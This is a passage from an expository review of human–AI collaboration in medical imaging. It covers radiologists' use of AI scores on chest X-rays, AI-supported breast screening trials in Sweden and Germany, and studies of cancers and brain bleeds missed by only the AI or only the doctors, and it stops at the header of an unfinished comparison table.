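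A hospital could use the AI's score for triage. Unlike CoDoC, which chooses between the AI and the clinic's usual readers, a policy based on this experiment must also specify whether the reader sees the AI's result.

### Why seeing the score could make a reading worse

Extra information can't harm people who use it perfectly, because they can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how radiologists combined the AI's score with their own opinion. They used a formula based on odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A 20% probability of disease, for example, means odds of 0.25.

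odds after seeing the score = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (radiologist's own odds)^*d*

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which the score should multiply the odds, so a strength of 0.5 halves them. For a perfect reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the strength of the evidence takes into account what the reader has already seen on the X-ray.

The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own opinion. The researchers call this automation neglect. If it were the only error, the AI would still help, because radiologists would adjust their assessments in the right direction, but by too little.

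The radiologists' other error, which can do harm, was to treat the AI's score as if it were independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow raises both the radiologist's estimate and the AI's score, a radiologist who adds the two together counts the shadow twice.

Suppose 15% of patients have a disease. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 20% chance. The AI's score alone implies 40%. Going from 15% to 40% multiplies the odds by 3.8. A radiologist who treated the score as independent evidence and gave it full weight would therefore multiply their own odds of 0.25 by 3.8 and arrive at 49%. With the estimated weights, the result is 29%.

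But perhaps the AI's score usually implies more than 40% on X-rays that the radiologist puts at 20%, because shadows that worry the radiologist a little tend to raise the score a lot. A score implying 40% is then slightly reassuring. If 15% of past patients with this combination had the disease, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate from 20% to 15% but instead raised it to 29%. For a healthy patient, the deviation grows from 0.20 to 0.29, and the radiologist may recommend an unnecessary follow-up.

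To test this explanation, the researchers estimated the correct update for each reading and compared it with the update a radiologist would make by treating the score as independent.

| Effect of treating the score as independent | Share of readings | Change in deviation when radiologists saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
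| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

A negative change is an improvement. The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, so the AI could affect many readings while barely changing the average.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. After the researchers corrected for each radiologist's tendency to state probabilities that were too high or too low, the estimated weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own opinion. The version of the formula that treats the AI's score as independent still fitted better than the alternatives.

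The AI's overstated scores may have added to the harm. In the first design, its scores averaged 0.31, although the specialists found the two conditions in only about 15% of cases. A radiologist who took the scores at face value would often raise an estimate that should have stayed the same, even without counting any evidence twice. Recalibrating the scores before showing them to radiologists would be an easy way to test how much of the harm comes from the overstatement.

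### Dividing the X-rays by cost

The policy that Agarwal and colleagues calculated doesn't depend on their formula for the radiologists' reasoning, because it uses the measured performance of each option. For each AI score, it picks the option with the lowest value of

*m* × (expected loss from wrong decisions) + cost of the reading

where *m* is the cost in dollars of one missed finding. A missed finding counts as a loss of 1. A false alarm counts as about half of that, because the typical radiologist's follow-up recommendations implied this ratio. A radiologist's reading costs $10, roughly what the researchers paid, whether or not the radiologist sees the AI's score. The AI's reading is free.

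A $10 reading is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than 10/*m*, where *m* is the cost of a missed finding in dollars. If a missed finding costs $100, the radiologist has to prevent the equivalent of more than 10 missed findings per 100 X-rays. That is a demanding condition, since the average loss of radiologists working alone was equivalent to 12.4 missed findings per 100. The threshold falls to one per 100 if a missed finding costs $1,000, and to one per 1,000 if it costs $10,000.

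The table shows results for airspace opacity. The last row shows what the policy would be if radiologists combined the AI's score with their own information perfectly.

| Readers | Cost of a missed finding | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with the AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | Under $100 | Almost all | Very few | Very few |
| As in the experiment | Very high | 49% | More than half of the other 51% | Less than half of the other 51% |
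| Perfect reasoners | $10,000 | 21% | None | 79% |

Real radiologists therefore take part in at most 51% of cases, and in most of those they work without the AI's score. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray alone, the policy with the fewest costly errors leads to better decisions and saves $4.90 per patient in reading costs, since the AI handles about half of the X-rays. The policy has radiologists read so many X-rays without the AI's score because they make errors in combining evidence. The perfect reasoners would use the score on every X-ray they read. Training that corrected radiologists' errors in combining evidence could change the policy completely.

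The harm from a missed opacity is hard to quantify, because the opacity may be an early cancer or a mild infection that would have cleared up by itself. The researchers don't choose a figure, so a hospital would have to choose its own before using the policy.

The calculation also considers one condition at a time, but a hospital saves a reading only if no radiologist has to open the X-ray for any reason. If the AI could handle 49% of X-rays for airspace opacity and 49% for heart abnormalities, and the two sets were unrelated, it could handle only 24% for both. The real sets probably overlap more, because many patients have nothing wrong with them. Still, each additional condition can lower the share but never raise it.

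The data for setting the boundaries were also limited. Only about 50 of the 324 patients had airspace opacity, and few X-rays had scores above 0.8, so the policy is little help in deciding who should read the X-rays that the AI scores as most abnormal. The researchers smoothed the estimates to reduce the influence of individual patients, and they found a similar pattern for cardiomediastinal abnormality. They did not test the policy on patients from another hospital.

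### Why the share is 51% here and 5% for retinal photographs

The 5% in the retinal study is the share of individual photographs that favoured the doctors. The 51% is the share of X-rays that a cost calculation assigns to radiologists, including many that the AI would have read correctly.

Suppose the AI gives uncertain scores to 510 of 1,000 X-rays and is wrong on 130 of them, while a radiologist would be wrong on 110. On the other 490, the AI is wrong on 20 and a radiologist would be wrong on 40. If errors are serious enough, all 510 uncertain X-rays should go to radiologists. But the AI is wrong on only 150 of the 1,000 X-rays, so at most 15% can favour the doctors in the sense used for the retinal photographs.

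The 51% is also a maximum, and the policy gets close to it only when a missed finding costs far more than the $10 reading.

The tasks differed too. The doctors in the retinal study erred on about 5.5% of the photographs, while the radiologists' recommendations in this experiment differed from the standard in about 27% of cases. When doctors and AI both make more errors, more cases can favour one or the other. The radiologists also had the clinical history for half of their readings, while the retinal doctors saw only the photograph. So the gap between 5% and 51% is not evidence that radiologists are ten times as useful alongside AI as eye doctors are.

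### Which radiologists benefit from the AI

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's help. If a hospital could tell in advance who they were, it could show the AI's score only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to predict who would improve among 140 of the participants, using all 15 conditions for which the AI gave a probability.

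The radiologists had between 1 and 45 years of experience (Rajpurkar, 2024, *Reporting Summary*). About a quarter specialised in the chest, and just over half had used AI tools before. None of these traits, separately or together, reliably predicted who would benefit from AI assistance. On a 100-point scale of error, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. When the radiologists were split by their actual results, which a hospital can't do in advance, one half improved by 0.47 points and the other got worse by 0.36.

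Skill without the AI didn't predict the benefit either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit on another, because using the same patients for both can make luck look like a benefit. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, but one has bad luck on the X-rays read without the AI. That radiologist looks weak at first, does about as well as the other with the AI, and so seems to have gained from it. When Yu and colleagues used the same patients for both measurements, each extra point of error without the AI was associated with an extra 0.36 points of benefit. With separate patients, the relationship was not distinguishable from chance.

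*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found a weak pattern among all 227 radiologists after taking into account their calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more from the AI, and among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated ones gained more. A typical difference between radiologists in accuracy went with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points in the gain, and a typical difference in calibration went with 0.5 points. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither effect was clearly different from zero, and the calibration effect also weakened under another common measure of calibration. The pattern may help explain why some people use AI better than others, but it is too weak for deciding who should see the AI's score.

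The AI's accuracy on the particular X-ray mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points, although this estimate comes from only 371 readings. The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Probabilities that were 20 to 40 points too high made readings worse by 2.9 points, while probabilities that were too low by the same amount were associated with an improvement of 2.7 points. This is consistent with overstated scores causing some of the harm, but Yu and colleagues warn that X-rays with different kinds of AI error also differ in other ways.

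Seeing the AI's score did the most harm on the X-rays where the AI was badly wrong, which are also the ones where a hospital most needs an independent doctor. A hospital can't withhold only the wrong scores, because nobody knows the size of the AI's error in advance. But it can withhold scores in the uncertain range, as the policy by Agarwal and colleagues mostly does.

Beyond chest X-rays, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies of three-dimensional mammograms, also found no significant improvement with AI help for either junior or senior radiologists.

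### Newer AI and more experienced users

The experiment tested a model from 2019, and a better one would move the boundaries. It might give fewer uncertain scores, which would leave fewer X-rays for the radiologists, or it might be right more often when its score is uncertain. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out in theory what happens as AI improves while doctors go on treating its advice as independent. The answer depends on how much of the AI's information the doctor already has:

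- If the overlap is small, the AI's advice helps even doctors who count some evidence twice.
- If it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes doctors worse and advice from a stronger one makes them better.
- If it is large, doctors do better without the advice until the AI is good enough to replace them.

In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best. The theory assumes that the overlap stays about the same while AI improves, and that doctors never learn to use its advice better.

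That second assumption may be wrong. The radiologists in the experiment had seen the AI's output on 50 example patients before they began, which is little practice compared with daily use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at an American health system that had introduced an AI tool. In the first year, radiologists there rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off, though some radiologists still rejected about half.

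The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. We can't tell which from the rates of agreement, because they don't show who was correct. If radiologists learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own, a hospital should send more X-rays to radiologists who can see the AI's score. If they come to accept whatever the AI flags, paying them $10 to look at its result adds little to using the AI alone, and the hospital should send the uncertain X-rays to radiologists who haven't seen it.

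## Breast screening programmes that let an AI score set the number of human readers

Most of the divisions of work described so far were simulated on past cases. Since 2021, breast screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have used AI scores on new mammograms. The radiologists could change how they worked in response to the AI, so the results include effects that a simulation can't capture.

### Double reading and arbitration

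In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If both clear it, the woman gets a normal result. If either flags something suspicious, the case goes to arbitration, where radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Sweden, two radiologists hold this discussion. In Germany, at least one head radiologist joins the two original readers.

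The second reader is there to catch cancers that the first one misses. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) analysed German data in which a single radiologist flagged only 86% to 87% of the cancers that double reading found. Arbitration then removes most of the false alarms. At a hospital in Stockholm, two readers flagged 4,104 of 55,581 women, 1,629 of them were recalled after arbitration, and 250 had cancer. Radiologists are scarce, and this took about 445 readings for each cancer found.

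Programmes have tried three main ways of using AI to reduce or redirect this work:

- The AI replaces one of the two radiologists, and arbitration settles disagreements as before.
- The AI's score sets the number of readers, so that most mammograms get one radiologist and those with the highest scores get two.
- The AI marks clearly normal mammograms and raises an alert if a radiologist clears one that it scored as highly suspicious. Researchers call this design decision referral, and the alert a safety net.

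### An AI in place of one reader

The Stockholm figures come from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram without seeing one another's answers, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to arbitration. This let the researchers count what each combination of readers would have found.

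| First readers | Sent to arbitration | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI halved the number of human readings and found 11 more cancers. It also sent 868 more women to arbitration, but even if each discussion took five times as long as a reading, the extra discussions would take only about 8% of the time saved. Arbitration rose much more in a simulation on 275,900 mammograms from two countries. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports an increase from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, though the total human workload still fell by 30% to 45%.

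The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls, but that reduction is probably too optimistic. The radiologists in arbitration knew when two colleagues had already cleared an image that the AI flagged, and they seldom recalled those women. They would not have had that reassurance in a programme where nobody had read the images first.

The AI's cut-off was also hard to set in advance. The researchers used older mammograms from two Stockholm hospitals to choose a cut-off at which one radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. In the trial, the radiologist and the AI found 4% more.

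### One reader or two, depending on the score

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by AI. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas for them on mammograms scoring 8 or more.

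*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group got a single reader. That works out at 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in workload that the trial measured. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.0 with double reading, with no significant increase in false alarms. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

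Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some may never have harmed the woman. A better sign is a fall in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that single reading of most mammograms did not raise the rate by more than that, but it didn't establish that the rate fell.

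Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Screening with AI found about 74 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 60 or so extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found, or ones that would never have caused symptoms. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), which is encouraging but could be chance.

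Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in this way, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A Spanish study published in March 2026 went further, with no radiologist reading the mammograms that the AI scored as low risk. The study assessed 31,301 women under both this strategy and ordinary double reading, and the AI strategy reduced the number of readings by 63.6%, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. ScreenPoint makes the software used in both this study and MASAI. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but so did recalls, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

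### Marking normal mammograms and raising alerts

Decision referral began with the 2022 study by Leibig and colleagues, which used past mammograms from eight German screening sites. The AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 1, and the researchers set two cut-offs. The AI decided the cases below the lower cut-off or above the upper one, and the radiologist's recorded decision stood for the rest.

The AI alone, with a single cut-off, performed worse than the average radiologist at two sites it had not been trained on. Its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the radiologist. Together, the AI and radiologist reached 89.8% and 94.3%, and the AI correctly marked 63% of all mammograms as normal. The AI could improve the result despite being the weaker reader because it made decisions only on the mammograms where it was most reliable. Its AUC on those mammograms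 was 0.982, compared with 0.951 on the full set.

The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI. It also included only cancers that double reading had found, so it could show the AI catching cancers missed by one reader but not those missed by both.

PRAIM tested the design in Germany's national programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. Radiologists who used the AI software could see which mammograms it had marked as normal, and they got a safety-net alert only after they had cleared an image it rated highly suspicious. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

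With AI, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, and arbitration was almost unchanged, at 112.7 per 1,000 with AI and 111.1 without. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram the AI had marked as normal, 30 seconds on an unmarked one and 99 seconds on one with an alert.

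These rates depend on a statistical adjustment, because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI's software, and some read the normal-marked ones there, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, recalls were higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues gave most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had marked them as normal. They applied the same method to a dummy intervention that should have had no effect and found only a 0.8% difference in cancer detection, which suggests that the adjustment worked.

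### Why the totals can improve without an estimate of the doctor's error

None of these programmes estimated how likely a radiologist was to misread a particular mammogram. CoDoC, which cut readings by two-thirds in a simulation on English mammograms, did use data on how often clinicians had been right at each AI score level. Leibig and colleagues also used radiologists' past decisions to choose their two cut-offs, but still ranked the cases by the AI's score alone.

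Ranking mammograms by AI score to decide which get a second reading can work well simply because cancer is more common among the high-scoring ones. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening. The 1,000 highest-scoring mammograms contain 40 obvious cancers, each of which a radiologist has a 98% chance of spotting, and 10 faint ones, each with a 50% chance. The other 9,000 contain 10 more faint cancers. If two readers err independently, a second reading of the high-scoring group finds about 3.3 cancers that the first reader missed, and a second reading of the other 9,000 finds 2.5. Second readings therefore find about 12 times as many extra cancers per mammogram in the high-scoring group.

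But most of the second readings in the high-scoring group are wasted. If a triage score could pick out the 200 mammograms in that group with faint signs, second readings of those 200 would find 2.5 of the 3.3 cancers. Assigning second readings by the AI's score works better than assigning them at random, but it doesn't identify the mammograms on which radiologists need help.

MASAI's results also don't separate the effect of this rule from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks. The marks might account for all the extra cancers found. To isolate the rule, a trial would have to show every radiologist the same AI information and vary only how mammograms were chosen for a second reading. Each woman in MASAI had her mammogram read under only one arrangement, so nobody knows which individual results would have been different under the other.

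### Cancers that only one side flagged

ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to a case-by-case comparison, because the AI and both radiologists read every mammogram. Subtracting the published totals gives the number of women flagged by only the AI, only the radiologists, or both.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 227 | 18.0% |
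| Only the AI | 1,898 | 19 | 1.0% |
| At least one radiologist but not the AI | 2,840 | 23 | 0.8% |

The radiologists caught 23 cancers that the AI had cleared, and the AI caught 19 that both radiologists had cleared. When the two sides disagreed, about 1 in 100 flags from either side turned out to be cancer. But two radiologists had checked for each of the 23 cancers, and the first reader flagged only 15 of them.

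If false alarms also count as errors, the AI was wrong on 2,939 mammograms, or 5.3%. It missed 23 cancers and flagged 2,916 women who turned out not to have cancer. At least one radiologist made the same mistake on 1,037 of those flags, so the share of mammograms favouring the doctors lies between 3.4% and 5.3%, close to the 5% on the retinal photographs. As in the thousand-image example, this share follows closely from the AI's error rate. Nearly all the mammograms favouring the doctors are false alarms by the AI, so a higher cut-off for the AI would shrink the share.

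The 23 cancers matter much more to patients than their number suggests, but finding each one took about 4,600 readings, because two radiologists read all 52,419 mammograms that the AI had cleared. After arbitration, 832 women from this group who did not have cancer were recalled. To find the 23 cancers with fewer readings and false recalls, a hospital would need a score that distinguished their mammograms from the others the AI had cleared.

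The count of 19 for the AI may be too low, because a cancer counted only if arbitration led to a recall and a biopsy. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, in a later analysis of the trial, arbitration recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by the radiologist. That is about 1.0 cancer per 100 flags for the AI and 0.5 for the radiologist, even though arbitration dismissed the AI's flags more often.

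A stricter standard for recall produces a higher share of cancers among the women recalled, so these percentages don't prove that the radiologists dismissed cancers. But they dismissed 1,811 flags that came only from the AI. If one in 100 of those women had cancer, the radiologists overlooked 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 they found. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to find out how many they overlooked. The trial also missed any cancers in women cleared by all three readers, so it can't show how often the radiologists and the AI missed the same cancer.

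### Alerts that readers accepted or dismissed

PRAIM's safety net recorded individual disagreements between radiologists and the AI as they happened. In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 mammograms that they had just cleared. They changed their minds on 1,077 and dismissed the other 1,156 alerts. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers found in the group.

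On those 204 mammograms, the AI was right and the radiologist's first answer was wrong. Eisemann and colleagues write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is true for the radiologist who saw the alert, but the other reader could have flagged some of them independently. About 30% of the cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Some of these women may therefore have had treatment they didn't need.

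The radiologists' first answer was nevertheless right far more often than the alert. No cancer was diagnosed in 873 of the women whose alerts they accepted, and 337 of these women had an unnecessary recall. Outcomes for the women with dismissed alerts will be clear only after two to three years of follow-up. If 5% of them had cancer, the radiologists missed 58 cancers and correctly dismissed about 1,100 alerts. Their first answer would then have been right on 88% of all the mammograms with an alert. A hospital that compared only error counts would ignore the alerts and miss up to 204 cancers. The alerts look well worth having, because they led to 1.7 unnecessary recalls per cancer found, compared with about six for all recalls in the group.

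Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied dismissed flags on mammograms whose diagnoses they already knew. Four radiologists in Strasbourg acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the areas marked by the first reader, who was either another radiologist or an AI. They dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI.

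Distrust of the AI also had benefits, mainly the removal of its false alarms. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct the error were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. Radiologists who knew whether the first reader was a human or an AI corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors, compared with 13.6% for those who didn't. A programme could therefore change how many cases favour the doctor by changing what it tells the radiologists. The distrust was partly justified, because the AI made many more false alarms than the human first readers in this study. However, a mammogram's score doesn't indicate how the radiologist will respond to it.

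### Cancers among the mammograms marked as normal

In PRAIM, the AI marked 154,891 mammograms in its group as normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among them, about one in 7,700 mammograms, and recalled 1,905 women to do so. In those 20 cases, the doctors were clearly right and the AI was wrong. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms marked normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

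The 20 cancers may understate what radiologists can find in this group. In the comparison group, the AI scored the mammograms but the radiologists read them without its software. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that the AI would have marked as normal, or about one in 4,300. At that rate, the radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. Their median reading time of 16 seconds suggests that they may have looked less carefully once they saw the mark. The numbers are small enough that chance is also a plausible explanation, and the two groups could have differed because radiologists chose whether to use the software. If the mark does make radiologists less careful, their results on marked mammograms don't measure how well they would read the same images without it.

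Radiologists also miss many of the cancers in mammograms that an AI scores low. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers mammograms with known outcomes. If the AI had marked the lowest-scoring 70% as normal, that group would have included 107 cancers that the screening radiologists found and 625 interval cancers, which appeared between screenings. The radiologists had cleared those 625 women as well, so their reading of the low-scoring mammograms caught only the 107. The 1% of mammograms that the AI scored as most suspicious included 147 interval cancers. An alert might have led radiologists to find some of these earlier, but only if they had accepted it.

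## Scans that only one side gets right: breast cancers, brain bleeds, lung nodules and fractures

In the Stockholm screening trial, radiologists and the AI each caught some breast cancers that the other missed. If the cancers that only radiologists catch shared a visible feature, such as a certain size or position, a hospital could send scans with that feature to a radiologist. Several research groups have therefore re-examined scans on which AI and radiologists disagreed and described what they saw.

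A feature is useful for triage only if the AI is more likely than the radiologist to err on scans that have it, and hospital staff know about it before anyone knows the correct diagnosis.

### Breast cancers

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studied cancers, selected from 1,829 mammograms taken at six European centres, on which a commercial AI and the original readers had disagreed. After exclusions, 15 cancers that the AI missed and 11 that human readers missed remained. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26 without knowing which side had missed which cancer.

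The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that humans missed. The radiologists reported suspicious calcifications (tiny calcium deposits) in 14% of their readings of the cancers the AI missed and in 29% of their readings of the cancers humans missed. The researchers suggest that humans tended to overlook cancers or dismiss their calcifications as harmless, while the AI tended to score lesions slightly too low.

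But the cancers that the AI missed were also hard for the 14 radiologists. They saw no lesion in 29% of their readings, and their median estimate of the chance of cancer was 15%, half their estimate for the other group. These cancers count as successes for the doctors because an earlier reader had caught them, but the next reader might not. Ten of the 11 cancers that humans missed came from one centre, in Padua. By the published definition, a cancer was "human-missed" if even one reader got it wrong. With 421 cancers and three to 14 readers for each mammogram, that rule should have produced far more than 11, so the researchers may have applied a stricter one.

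Other studies differ on whether AI or radiologists tend to miss smaller cancers. In the Strasbourg study by Sossavi and colleagues, the eight cancers that the AI missed averaged 10 mm, and the 15 that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16 mm. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, by Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), two radiologists and a different AI product independently read the mammograms of 15,356 German women. The AI found 36 of the 39 invasive cancers no larger than 10 mm, and the average radiologist found 28.

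Results for lobular cancer, which tends to grow in thin strands instead of a lump, are more consistent, but they favour the AI. In the German study, the AI found 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers and the average radiologist found seven. In Strasbourg, lobular cancers made up six of the 15 cancers that human readers missed, but only 15 of the 95 cancers overall. A hospital can't use this for triage because a pathologist identifies the type later, from a biopsy.

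Lists of cancers that AI tends to miss also don't reliably show where doctors do better. *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Korean study in which AI missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers, most often the hormone-sensitive ones. AuntMinnie gives the miss rates as 17.2% for these cancers, 14.5% for triple-negative cancers (which lack the three usual drug targets) and 9% for cancers driven by the HER2 protein.

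All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in the German study were slow-growing and hormone-sensitive. The AI missed six of the 59 cancers of this kind and five of the 40 other invasive cancers, so its error rate was similar for both. The average radiologist missed 19 of the 59 and four of the 40. The difference between the AI and the radiologists came almost entirely from the radiologists' errors. A hospital that looked only at the AI's misses wouldn't see this, and might conclude that radiologists should concentrate on finding the hormone-sensitive cancers that the AI misses.

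In the Korean study, radiologists also missed about a third of the cancers that the AI missed. Looking back, radiologists judged 62% of the AI's misses to be actionable, meaning that the mammogram showed enough to justify further tests. Dense breast tissue accounted for 56 of these misses, and the cancer's location outside the usual area of breast tissue accounted for 22.

Staff know some features in advance, such as earlier surgery. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, studied 454 women in Seoul who had been treated for cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. Both the AI and the radiologists found 205 of the new cancers on the mammograms. The AI alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145. If the AI's misses had been unrelated to the radiologists', both would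 have missed about 85 cancers.

Of the 38 cancers that only radiologists found, 26 were in women who had had a tumour removed but kept the breast. The researchers suggest that radiologists are better at recognising changes left by surgery. However, the AI alone found 27 cancers in the same group. Among women who had lost the whole breast, the AI alone found 39 and the radiologists alone found 12. A hospital could therefore use the type of operation to predict where the AI's advantage disappears, but not to identify a group in which radiologists find more cancers.

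Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested whether cancers that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. They used 729 cancers from a programme with double reading. A panel looked at the women's earlier mammograms and judged that both readers had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of cases. Two AI models flagged most of these missed cancers (83% and 80%), but they flagged a larger share of those the programme had caught (90% and 87%). Both models also did better when two radiologists agreed closely on where the lesion was. The panel could label only cancers visible in hindsight, so the models would probably find a smaller share of all missed cancers.

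A pilot study from the same Sydney group, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite. In it, 35 readers and an AI assessed 30 mammograms with calcifications, ten of them from women with cancer. Most readers were wrong on six cases and the AI on seven, and only one cancer was missed by both.

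The AI and most readers were both wrong on one of the 30 mammograms, which is about what chance would produce. Among the ten cancers, the AI missed two and most readers missed four, so unrelated errors would overlap on 0.8 cases on average. Among the 20 women without cancer, the AI raised five false alarms and most readers raised two, which adds 0.5, for an expected overlap of 1.3 cases. The researchers also chose the AI's cut-off using the same 30 mammograms, and a different cut-off would have changed which cases the AI got wrong.

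### Bleeds in the brain

Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, examined 3,409 emergency head CT scans from 67 Moscow hospitals, of which 1,101 showed a brain bleed. Three commercial AI products each analysed about a third of the scans. The products missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, but they never missed the same one. The researchers call this complete complementarity and see in it the potential to eliminate almost all missed bleeds.

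With so few misses, however, an overlap would have been surprising. The AI missed 4.1% of the bleeds and the radiologists 1.1%. If the misses were unrelated, the number that both missed would average

1,101 × (45/1,101) × (12/1,101) = 0.49

and there would be no shared misses at all about 60% of the time. Zero is therefore the most likely result for two readers who err independently, and it is no evidence of special complementarity.

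The design also makes the zero hard to interpret. The radiologists could see the AI's results, so they missed 12 bleeds that the AI had already marked for them. The researchers don't know why. The two experts who set the reference standard also saw both the radiologist's report and the AI's result. A bleed missing from both was probably the hardest kind for the experts to notice, and if they overlooked it, the study counted the scan as normal.

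In two later studies, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared the commercial program Aidoc with trainee radiologists on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva. The reference standard was the senior radiologist's final report, which started from the trainee's draft. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared Aidoc and two unnamed products with the on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, on the scans of 3,902 patients at a Stockholm hospital.

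| Study | Bleeds | Missed by AI | Missed by doctors | Missed by both, if unrelated | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
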